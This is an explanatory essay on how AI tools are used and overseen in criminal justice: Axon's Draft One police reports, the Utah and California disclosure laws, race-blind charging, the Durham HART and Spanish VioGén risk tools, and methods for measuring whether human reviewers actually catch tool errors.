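Prosecutors' best-documented use of AI is sorting evidence. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie, 2026), an article by a retired judge and a serving prosecutor, describes the process. Lawyers mark a sample of files as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns from their choices and then classifies the rest, which may run to millions. In civil cases this has proved faster and more accurate than human review. Prosecutors in Salt Lake County use AI to review evidence, and their district attorney says that humans remain in control (KSL, *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*).

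How much control prosecutors have depends partly on the files that the software sets aside. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that helps the defendant, under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). A message about a dentist's appointment may look irrelevant to a burglary but give the suspect an alibi. If lawyers read 300 randomly chosen files from the discarded pile and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded files are relevant. If the pile holds a million files, several thousand could still be relevant, so the defence needs to be able to search it too.

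Software can also direct prosecutors' attention to particular defendants. In 2010 the Manhattan District Attorney's office set up a unit that listed people it believed were driving crime and alerted prosecutors automatically when police arrested one of them. People chose the names, but an alert can still influence how a prosecutor sees a shoplifting case before she has read the evidence.

Evidence that software suggests charges is much weaker. Wroblewski mentions AI support for charging decisions but names no office that uses it. In 2021 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers in Shanghai had built a program that chose charges for eight common offences from case descriptions, with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers presumably counted a charge as correct if human prosecutors had brought the same one, so the figure would measure agreement with prosecutors. One of the offences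 was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that Chinese authorities often use against dissidents. A program that learned from such cases would reproduce those charges, and this measure would count them as correct.

For now, AI probably influences more charging decisions through the police report than through any tool in the prosecutor's own office.

### How Draft One turns sound into a report

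Axon sells Draft One as a way to save officers time on paperwork. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI for reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She picks the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details she might add, which she can type or dictate. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person, as if she had written it.

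The model works from the words on the recording, not the video, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. It leaves a bracketed placeholder where it lacks a fact, and the officer must deal with each one before submitting the report. Axon advises officers to describe what they see while still at the scene. This makes the draft fuller, but if an officer calls out that a man is reaching for something, her guess may appear in the report as fact.

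Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, where a mistake would do the most harm, but an agency can turn it on for both.

Agencies can also choose two safeguards against officers who don't read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a reference to a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This would stop an officer who reads nothing, but one who skims will notice a squirrel and may still miss a wrong street name. The other safeguard requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moving words and replacing placeholders both count as changes. With a 400-word draft and a 10% minimum, an officer who fills in eight placeholders with five words each meets the requirement without correcting any sentence the model wrote.

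Some officers may be unable to check the draft against the recording. When an agency creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One, but they cannot play the recordings until an administrator grants them permission.

### What the signature shows

Before submitting the report, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it, has made any necessary edits and believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". Agencies can change this wording.

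An officer could honestly sign an AI-drafted report because she remembers the incident and the draft matches her memory. She could also honestly sign it because the account is fluent and sounds right, or because she missed a mistake. Psychologists have known for decades that people can absorb details from a later account and then remember them as their own experience. Seattle OPA (2025), the city's police watchdog, notes that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes AI-written reports partly because of a "possible loss of human memory".

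An officer generally has to justify a search by what she knew when she made it. Suppose her microphone picks up a passenger muttering that the driver has a knife. She doesn't hear the remark, but searches the car anyway and finds the knife. The AI draft, made from the recording, mentions the remark before the search, so the report contains a good reason for the search that she didn't have at the time. She may not notice, since everything in the report happened.

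Police reports were imperfect records of officers' memories before AI too, because many officers watch their own video before writing and some copy stock phrases from one report to the next. But an account in the officer's own words at least shows what she thought worth mentioning. Axon's Draft One collects something close to such an account when the officer types or dictates extra details before the draft appears. Axon doesn't store those details, although the log records that she provided them. Keeping them would give a prosecutor better evidence of what the officer remembered than her signature does, especially if she provided them before seeing the software's suggestions.

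### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using AI for reports, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One in July 2025, based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the system did not save the first draft, so once an officer had pasted the text into her report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written. An Axon product manager had explained this choice to police at a public discussion: "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

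The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed for it, but not what the officer had changed. Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each one to include a sentence naming the software. On at least three occasions, a bug had also let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

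Another Axon executive defended the deletion by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. EFF seems right. Unlike an officer's discarded sentences, which show how she chose her words, the model's draft shows which statements came from software that did not witness the events.

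Axon has since changed the product. According to its guide, agencies in the United States can now keep the original draft, and administrators can run a report on who uses the tool. Retention is off by default, and the system saves only the first draft. A supervisor can compare that draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed overall, but can't tell whether the officer checked an unchanged sentence against the recording or didn't read it.

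The number of edits may also become less informative. Axon plans to have Draft One learn each agency's preferred style so that officers need to make fewer changes. This is sensible, but a supervisor who sees few edits will then find it harder to tell whether the draft was good or the officer reviewed it carelessly.

### Prosecutors who refused, and the evidence on time

In September 2024, King County prosecutors told local police in a memo that they would not accept reports written with AI's help. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes this as the first public refusal by an American prosecutor's office. In the memo, which GeekWire published, chief deputy Daniel Clark describes an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Clark expected busy officers to miss such errors. An officer who then swore in court that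 the report was accurate would be wrong, and without the first draft she could not prove that the software had made the mistake. Prosecutors might have to disclose her as an unreliable witness in later cases.

The first draft protects honest officers as well as defendants. It also makes it harder for officers to blame the software for their own lies.

Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation, that its studies had found the reports to be of high quality, and that an officer must edit, review and approve each one. This does not answer Clark's objection that officers would still miss things when they reviewed the reports. Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded prosecutors, complained in 2025 that nobody could assess how well the tool worked without public test results.

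A ban also depends on officers admitting what they used. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports on a complaint that accused a Seattle sergeant of writing internal reports with ChatGPT and other tools. The sergeant acknowledged using AI. A general chatbot leaves no entry in the police department's logs, so a ban on Draft One could lead some officers to use tools that are harder to audit.

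AI drafting may not save as much time as its marketing suggests. Axon claims that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). In *No Man's Hand*, Adams and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, and found that AI drafting had no significant effect on how long the reports took. The model has probably improved since then, but careful checking still takes time, so a department whose report-writing time halves should find out whether officers have stopped reading the drafts.

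### The laws in Utah and California

Both states require a label and a signature, but the signatures mean different things. The table compares the states' requirements with Draft One as Axon supplies it.

| | Utah, since May 2025 | California, since January 2026 | Draft One's standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report must disclose | That it contains AI-generated content | That AI wrote all or part of it, and which program | The agency may add a header or footer. |
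| What the signer confirms | Having read and reviewed it for accuracy | Having reviewed it, and that the facts are true and correct | That it matches the officer's recollection |
| Whether the agency keeps the first draft | Not required | Yes, for as long as the final report | No, unless the agency switches this on |
| Whether a log shows who used AI and on which recording | Not required | Yes | Yes |

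The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also requires every agency to adopt a policy on generative AI. A follow-up bill passed the Utah Senate by 28 votes to none in February 2026 but died in the House in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The bill would still have let courts use evidence from agencies that had broken its rules.

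California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, covers both drafts that AI makes from camera recordings and reports that it expands from an officer's dictation. The law has already had an effect outside the state. EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it kept no drafts, and Axon's guide says that the retention feature supports new legislation of this kind. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the draft with the final report, so a police department could store both and never learn how often its officers correct a mistake.

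### Hiding race from the prosecutor

Software can also change what a prosecutor reads without recommending anything. In 2019 the San Francisco District Attorney's office began using a program that hides signs of race in police reports. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built the program and describe it in *Blind Justice* (2021). The program masks explicit mentions of race, names, physical details such as hair colour, and locations, since a neighbourhood can suggest who lives there. Neutral labels let the reader follow who did what. The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the masked report, then opens the full file and must explain any change to that decision.

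Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that readers struggled to guess a suspect's race from the masked reports, which kept most of their other content. Charging rates hardly changed, but there was little sign that the office's prosecutors had treated similar suspects differently by race before the program began, so masking had little bias to remove. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) similarly found no detectable effect on charges when they gave 467 American prosecutors an invented case and randomly varied the suspect's race and class. Masking may still help in an office where prosecutors are biased, but nobody seems to have tested it in one.

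California has required race-blind charging since January 2025, with exceptions for some crimes, such as homicides and hate crimes. Staff or software must mask information in the file that could reveal race, and a prosecutor then decides only whether to charge. A second review, using the full file, determines the charges. If the two reviews disagree about whether to charge, the office must record the change and the reason for it.

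Ravid and Haim (2022), in *Progressive Algorithms*, describe a clash between reformers who want better prosecutors and reformers who want algorithms to limit human discretion. Race-blind charging largely avoids this clash because the tool gives the prosecutor no answer to copy and leaves her discretion intact. It also records what she thought before and after learning the suspect's race, which few other tools do.

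The software cannot correct what happened before it received the report. Police may have stopped the man because he was Black, and his long record may partly reflect earlier stops of the same kind. Masking can also hide evidence. If a witness described a white robber and the suspect is Black, the masked report omits the best reason not to charge him, and the prosecutor will find it only if she reads the full file with an open mind.

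### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts how police relying on a face search wrongly linked Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, to bank fraud in North Dakota. A state's attorney's office charged her, and officers in another state arrested her on 14 July 2025. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The police later admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency". Vagle finds it unclear how much anyone did to corroborate the match before the warrant.

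Each person in such a chain can act reasonably from their own point of view. The detective expects the other agency to have verified its match, the prosecutor expects the detective to have investigated, and the judge expects the prosecutor not to bring a hopeless case. Suppose, with invented figures, that three reviewers make independent mistakes and that each would catch 60% of false matches if they knew nobody else would check. If all three work that hard, about 6% of false matches get through. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20%, about 51% get through, which is more than the 40% that one reviewer would miss if she knew she was the only safeguard.

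A chain of AI tools can also make a mistake look confirmed. Suppose a suspect says "I never hit him" beside a busy road, and the transcript reads "I hit him". The drafted report then contains an admission. The officer remembers the conversation as confused and signs the report. The prosecutor's software summarises the recording from the same transcript and lists the admission too. She sees two documents that agree, but they don't corroborate each other because both rely on the same transcription error. Somebody has to listen to the recording to find it.

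A trial might expose problems with an officer's report, but most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so usually no lawyer cross-examines the officer. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the state's public defenders' association says police narratives too often "become the default truth".

In November 2026 a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, refused to rely on a drunk-driving arrest report that disclosed the use of AI. According to Hatchett (2026), in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the judge said the use of AI made it impossible to determine probable cause, and released the suspect. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) adds that the judge did not rule out the case returning to court. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure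 Guidance* (2026) reports that the court had too little information about AI's role in this case and in a domestic violence case, and that county prosecutors then circulated proposed wording for police disclosures.

The judge's position is understandable, but a label alone leaves a court to choose between ignoring it and rejecting a report that may be entirely accurate. If judges often reject labelled reports, officers will have a reason to leave the label off.

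### What the prosecutor needs to be told

MacKenzie proposes treating each step of AI processing as part of the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. The record would list the original file, the tool and its version, the settings and the output. A prosecutor also needs to know what people did with that output. The entries below are invented.

| What she needs to know | Too vague to help | Specific enough to act on |
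|---|---|---|
| Which tools contributed, and who ran them | "AI assisted this investigation." | "A neighbouring force ran the face search. Draft One wrote the first draft of my report." |
| What the tool used and returned | "The system identified the suspect." | "The search used one blurred image and returned two men." |
| What the officer knows without the tool | "I have reviewed this report." | "I saw the knife when I opened the door. I learned of the passenger's remark from the transcript." |
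| Who checked the output, and against what | "A supervisor approved it." | "My sergeant read the report but did not play the recording." |
| What nobody has checked, and what does not fit | The form has no such question. | "Nobody has asked for his shift record. The witness described a taller man." |

The last row matters most because it stops the prosecutor from assuming that somebody has checked when nobody has said so. Police have the least reason to fill in that row, so a form should require an answer.

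A prosecutor can't replay every recording, but she can find the few sentences the charge depends on. If the case rests on an admission, she can listen to that half-minute of the recording herself. If it rests on an uncorroborated face match, she can send the file back and ask for the shift record before charging anyone. The defence and the judge also need to know what she finds. MacKenzie argues that a prosecutor who fails to disclose a tool's limits, particularly its error rates or known biases, may breach both *Brady* and her professional duties.

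## Measuring whether officers change the outcome: two police risk tools

Police in Durham, in north-east England, and across Spain have used risk scores in many real cases. An often cited finding from Durham is that custody officers predicted reoffending almost as accurately as the software did. The one often cited from Spain is that officers keep the software's rating about 95% of the time. Neither finding shows whether officers made any decision better, although the Durham one may seem to support having a human in the loop and the Spanish one to count against it. To find out, a force has to know which outputs were wrong, what officers did about them, and what happened afterwards.

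### Durham's 509 trees

Criminologists at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Durham Constabulary and installed it in 2016. When a suspect arrived in custody, HART forecast their offending over the next two years. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Moderate risk" meant only less serious offences, and "low risk" meant none.

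HART was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, such as whether the suspect is under 25 and how many earlier arrests he has, and each route through the questions ends in one of the three bands. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so a random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of old cases and a random selection of facts, then uses the band that the most trees reach. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes a forest of 509 trees trained on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 facts about each. Most concerned the suspect's criminal record, and others included age, sex, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the suspect, whether or not those reports were true.

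Urwin was Durham's head of criminal justice, and the model's designer, Geoffrey Barnes, supervised her thesis, so hers is an insider's account, though a frank one. In one of her case studies, the trees cast 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so HART forecast low risk. An officer who saw only that forecast would not know that the margin was two votes. Police later arrested the suspect for arson and grievous bodily harm. HART forecasts arrests, which can themselves be mistaken, so this counted as one of its worst errors even though a court acquitted the suspect.

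The designers of a random forest can make some errors count for more than others. Durham most wanted to avoid rating someone low who then committed a serious offence, so HART was designed to err towards rating people too high. Urwin tested it on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to build it. HART was right 62.8% of the time. Only about 2% of the people it rated low went on to commit a serious offence. Two thirds of the people it rated high did not go on to commit a serious offence, and 12% of them committed no further offence at all, as far as Durham's records showed.

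HART gave a high rating to just over half of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence. The University of Cambridge quotes Barnes as calling the system "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error, but a tool that rated everyone low would have scored 88% by the same measure, because only 12% of all the suspects went on to commit a serious offence.

A suspect whom HART wrongly rated high could lose the chance to avoid prosecution, unless the custody officer stepped in. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate rating made a suspect eligible for Durham's Checkpoint programme, which tries to deal with the causes of a suspect's offending instead of prosecuting them. The Law Gazette reports that participants signed a four-month contract, and that fewer than 5% had failed it at the time.

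HART used only Durham's own records, so officers could add information it lacked. Someone with a long record in Newcastle and none in Durham would have no criminal history in HART's data. In two of Urwin's nine case studies, the Police National Computer held criminal history that HART lacked, and an officer could have looked it up. But officers could not realistically check how HART reached its results, because the model contained more than 4.2 million decision points.

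### Officers against the algorithm

Durham also asked its officers to forecast whether police in the Durham area would arrest each suspect again within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious. The answers put the suspect in one of HART's three bands. In a sample of 888 cases from autumn 2016, the system hid HART's forecast so that officers could not copy it.

Officers agreed with HART in 56% of cases. They rated 6% of suspects as high risk, while HART rated 15% as high risk, and they agreed with only one in ten of HART's high-risk ratings. Nearly two thirds of their forecasts were "moderate". Urwin suggests that officers chose the middle band because they were unsure and did not want to be badly wrong in either direction.

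The forecasts could not be checked until two years had passed. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. HART's low-risk ratings were right 78.8% of the time and the officers' 66.5%, so about one in five people HART rated low risk came back into custody, compared with about one in three of those the officers rated low risk. Thompson also gives figures of 89.8% for HART and 81.2% for officers among people who returned for a serious offence. These are probably the shares that each did *not* rate as low risk, since HART had rated only about half of such people high risk in 2013.

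The low-risk result is fairly good evidence that the software was better than officers at identifying people who would not reoffend. The near-tie in overall accuracy is harder to interpret, because that measure counts all mistakes equally and HART's designers deliberately accepted more mistakes overall to avoid the ones they feared most. Neither the software nor the officers did very well. In the 2013 data, labelling every suspect moderate risk would have been right 48% of the time.

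The bigger limitation for anyone designing a human role is that the comparison tested officers and HART separately, so it could not show what an officer using HART would do. Officers might have used the national computer to correct HART's forecasts, or they might have replaced their own good forecasts with HART's bad ones. The comparison also didn't score officers or HART on whether the right people went to Checkpoint.

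Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson said this was because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet the proper standards of legal and ethical oversight. As of January 2022, Barnes had not yet published the full study.

### How Spain's police rate the danger to a woman

VioGén has run since 2007 and covers women whose partners or former partners have been violent to them. The current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), says that police have used VioGén for more than seven million risk assessments.

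An officer investigating a report fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The victim must never fill it in herself. Officers should check what she says against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and they can redo the form for up to 72 hours as they learn more. The software then rates the risk of another attack as low, medium, high or extreme, and the police must provide the protection set for that level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, this protection ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Police then repeat the assessment at set intervals, within 72 hours for an extreme rating but up to 90 days for a low one.

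The protocol allows officers to raise the rating if they have seen signs of danger that the form does not capture, but they cannot lower a rating that is too high. This restriction is understandable, because a woman may be killed if an officer wrongly lowers her rating. But guarding someone who is safe takes up limited police time that someone in danger may need.

The 95% figure appears in nearly everything written about VioGén. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes it to officials. The ministry has revised its protocol at least three times since 2014. Either officers' behaviour has hardly changed in those ten years or people keep repeating an old number.

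Eticas, an organisation that investigates the social effects of algorithms, concludes in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That claim is stronger than the figure supports. An officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the rating suggests can go back to the form and ask her about indicators marked unknown. If the rating then rises, it does so without an override. Officers also can't lower a rating, so an officer who disagreed with half the ratings might still change very few.

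Still, there are good reasons to worry about the ratings that officers leave unchanged. The Star reports ministry figures showing that about 14% of women rated low, and 8% of those in the still lower "negligible" band, reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women (56%) had been in one of those two bands. That share has to be compared with the share of all women who are rated low. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports that 84% of the 106,992 active cases in October 2026 were rated low and under 1% high or extreme. If the ratings were worthless, we would expect about 84% of the women killed to have had a low rating, but the review found 56%. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different years and different sets of cases. It suggests that the ratings carry some information but miss many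 of the worst cases.

### What auditors found and what the ministry changed

Eticas (2024) offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit. Officials liked the idea but never took it up, so Eticas worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived domestic violence. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score. These percentages may not hold for other women, because those who reach a support organisation may have had worse experiences. An external audit also can't establish which ratings officers should have raised, because that requires the case files.

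The new protocol, in force since the end of June 2025, addressed some of the criticism. It abolished the lowest risk band, which the ministry admits was hard to reconcile with the serious assaults that some women rated in it later suffered. It also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to keep proof that they did. A woman who knows that her rating rests on a wrong answer can now tell the officer, who can then act on that information.

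*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. This percentage proves little by itself, since nobody knows what it should be. The article also gives a figure that seems more telling: in October, 14,037 cases had VioGén's separate flag for signs of potentially lethal violence, but only 1,046 active cases had a high or extreme rating. Most of the flagged cases must therefore have been rated medium or low. These are the obvious cases in which an officer might consider raising the level, and it would be useful to know how often officers do.

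Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the interior ministry is preparing a new protocol with extra risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, though the next government will have to introduce it. The new factors may improve the scores, provided the analysts also looked at similar cases in which nobody died, because a trait shared by most of the killers may be just as common among the other men in the system.

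The ministry defends the present arrangement by saying that the officer takes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, and that VioGén does not learn or alter its thresholds. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who has run it since its early days, told Australia's ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the tool and that it reduces the bias in their subjective judgments. He may well be right, since a form that makes every officer ask about threats and weapons is better than relying on whoever happens to be on shift. But the protocol lets officers change the result in only one direction, and López-Ossorio declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. An officer who doesn't know how heavily the software weighs a threat can't easily tell whether the rating already reflects it.

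### Six measures and their traps

A force that wanted to test the ministry's defence, or Eticas's criticism, would have six obvious things to measure.

| Measure | What it is | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The share of decisions that match the output | Two good judges agree often, and so do two that make the same mistakes. |
| Override rate | The share of decisions that depart from the output | It counts good and bad overrides alike. |
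| Share of overrides that were right | Correct overrides divided by all overrides with a known outcome | An officer who overrides only the most glaring error in a year scores 100%. |
| Time per case | The time from opening the case to deciding it | The officer may have been reading the file or eating lunch. |
| Change from a recorded first judgment | How often officers switch after they see the output | A careless first entry makes the tool look influential. |
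| Differences by group | Any of the above, by race, sex or age | Equal override rates can leave unequal errors. |

Part of any agreement rate is due to chance. In the Durham sample, officers' forecasts matched HART's 56% of the time. If the officers had assigned the same numbers of high, moderate and low forecasts at random, the forecasts would still have matched about 45% of the time, mostly because both officers and HART gave "moderate" forecasts so often.

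The larger problem, as with the Colombian captains, is that an agreement rate can't tell agreement from deference. Raji and Liu separate the two in their model of judges. If *a* is the share of cases in which officers would agree with the tool unaided, and *g* is the share of the remaining cases in which they give way to it, then

agreement rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g*.

The same 95% agreement rate can reflect very different behaviour by officers. If they would have agreed with the tool in 90% of cases anyway, they gave way in half of their disagreements, which suggests they still use their judgment. If they would have agreed in only 56%, as in Durham, they gave way in almost nine disagreements out of ten, which suggests they have stopped using it.

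A force can measure *g* directly if officers record their own judgment before seeing the tool's. Durham came close to doing this. Its officers had recorded their own forecasts in 888 cases, and about 389 of these differed from HART's. If the screen had then shown officers HART's forecast and asked for a second answer, the force could have used those 389 cases to measure how far the tool moved officers' forecasts. It would also have needed the outcomes to tell whether the tool moved them in the right direction.

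Decision times are mainly useful for ruling out a real review. If a file takes four minutes to read and an officer decides most cases in 30 seconds, the officer isn't reading most of the files in full. A longer time doesn't prove that the officer read the file, and officers who learn that a supervisor is checking times can leave files open. It helps to look at individual cases as well as the average, since an officer who spends ten seconds on easy cases and half an hour on hard ones may be doing the job very well.

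Group differences in override rates need the most care to interpret. Suppose a tool overrates young Black men twice as often as white men. A good officer will then override it more often for young Black men, and a supervisor who demands equal override rates would preserve the bias. A better approach is to compare, within each group, how many of the tool's errors officers corrected and how many errors they added. This requires a large sample from each group. Some 97% of the people arrested in Durham were white, so a sample of 888 would contain only about 27 people who were not, far too few to show how officers treated them.

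### The same override rate, better and worse

In an invented example, a tool that answers yes or no is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and two police stations each override it 50 times.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool alone | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides that created an error | 10 | 40 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 170 | 230 |
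| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the tool's errors that officers caught | 20% | 5% |

Officers at station A removed 30 errors and those at station B added 30, yet the two stations have the same override rate. Spain's 5% override rate could come from officers who remove errors or from officers who add them.

Station B's overrides were exactly as accurate as chance, since 50 random overrides would, on average, also correct ten errors and create 40. With a yes-or-no tool, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

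Station A does well, but its officers still let 160 of the 200 errors through, so a force needs both of the last two rows. The share of overrides that were right measures whether officers override in the right cases, and the share of errors caught measures how much they protect the public.

Even the drop from 200 errors to 170 is not necessarily an improvement, because some errors do more harm than others. If the 40 corrections each spared somebody a night in a cell, but two of the ten new errors were releases that led to stabbings, a reasonable person might prefer the original 200 errors. A force should count wrongful detentions and wrongful releases separately and decide beforehand how to weigh them.

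### The outcomes nobody sees

The table can be used only if someone knows which answers were wrong. With risk scores, as in the custody cases above, nobody can see whether the score was wrong once the person is detained.

Protection causes the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose VioGén rates a woman's risk as extreme, the police guard her, and nothing happens. The rating may have been a false alarm, or the guard may have kept the man away. A simple count of accuracy would record the rating as an error even if the police had prevented an attack. In Durham, Checkpoint was meant to turn moderate-risk offenders into low-risk ones. Whenever it succeeded, it made HART's forecast of a new offence look wrong.

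The accuracy of officers' overrides is especially hard to measure in VioGén, because officers can only raise a risk rating and a higher rating brings more protection. That protection helps prevent the violence that would have shown the override was right.

Leaving out the cases with missing outcomes makes the measurement worse. If a custody officer releases someone against the tool's advice and that person reoffends, the records show the error. But they can't show that detaining someone against the tool's advice was a mistake, because nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. A force that counted only known outcomes would therefore conclude that its officers were too lenient, whether or not they were.

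Random assignment avoids part of this problem, as in the Dane County trial. If researchers choose at random who works with the tool, a difference in total arrests, attacks or nights in cells is probably due to the tool. Randomising officers instead of cases also avoids a risk that Raji and Liu saw in that trial, that habits would carry over from one case to another. They also model two reasons why officials might follow a tool less over time. Officials can act on only so many high-risk warnings, so they may respond to fewer as the number grows, and they may lose trust after seeing the tool's mistakes. If so, a trial with a strict threshold could be a poor guide to what happens after somebody lowers it.

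Staggered introduction is often easier for a police force to accept. A force with eight custody suites could draw lots for the order and give the tool to one more suite every two months. During the rollout, it can compare the suites that have the tool with those still waiting, and every suite eventually gets it. This comparison also guards against confusing the tool's effect with a change that affects every suite, like the rise in recorded violence that Urwin found in Durham from 2013. But eight suites is a small number, officers carry habits with them when they move between suites, and a two-year forecast can't be checked before the last suite has joined. Data on nights in custody and referrals to diversion are available much sooner.

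In Spain, the ministry could randomise what officers see, since it would be wrong to withhold protection from women at random. Half of the officers would see the software's rating straight away, as now, and the other half would first record their own assessment of the risk level. Every woman would receive at least the protection that the software's rating requires, and more if the officer thought she needed it. If officers who judged first raised more ratings, the ministry would know that seeing the rating first had made officers less likely to raise it. It would still have to find out whether the extra protection prevented attacks.

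Trials like these measure the average effect of an arrangement. They can't show whether a particular sergeant was right about a particular man.

### Planting errors on purpose

A force can test officers without waiting for outcomes by giving them some outputs it already knows are wrong. The easiest errors to plant are wrong facts. A tester could take a closed case, add a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, and recalculate the score. On a VioGén form, the tester could mark death threats as absent when the woman's statement describes one. An officer who reads the file can catch either mistake without having to predict anything.

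Suppose officers review 100 such cases and catch 30. The best estimate of their catch rate is 30%, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 39%. This is precise enough to refute a claim that officers catch half of all mistakes, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 25% from one of 35%. Catching 34 out of 100 the next year would therefore not be good evidence of improvement. To halve the width of the interval, the force needs four times as many cases. It needs even more if a few officers do all the reviewing, because ten cases from one careless officer reflect that officer's performance more than the force's.

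The test must also include correct outputs, because an officer who rejects everything will catch all 100 errors. If the officers also review 900 correct outputs and wrongly reject 5% of them, they add 45 errors while catching 30, so the tool would have made fewer errors without them.

Planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and be about as rare, because officers who know that half the cases contain planted errors will look much harder than officers who see one a month. The force must also ensure that no test case affects a real suspect or victim, which is a good reason to use closed files. Catching a conviction wrongly entered on a record shows only that an officer reads carefully. The officer might still miss a score that is misleading even though every fact is correct, as it might be for a man who has just lost his job and started following his former wife.

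### The records to keep

All of this depends on what the force writes down at the time. For every case, including those in which the officer agreed with the tool, it should keep:

- the output as the officer saw it, with the time, the data behind it, the version of the tool and the thresholds in force
- the officer's first judgment, if the procedure asks for one, in a form that nobody can edit later
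- the final decision, who made it, how long it took and the reasons, whether or not it matched the output
- the information the officer used that the tool did not have
- what the police then did, such as detaining, protecting or diverting someone
- what happened afterwards, with separate entries for "no new offence" and "unknown, because we held him"
- the person's age, sex and ethnicity, so that analysts can compare groups
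- the results of tests with known errors, including the correct outputs that officers rejected.

The force also has to keep these records beyond the end of the forecast period. HART's forecast for someone who entered custody in Durham in October 2017 could still prove wrong in October 2019, and the force stopped using HART less than a year later.

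## Who answers for errors, and when human review cannot justify a tool

A police force that tests its officers by planting errors in a tool's output may find that they catch very few. By then it has probably bought the tool and made arrests with it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that agencies should produce evidence that human review works before they adopt a tool, and that without this evidence, promising human review can do more harm than good.

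### Green's case against relying on review

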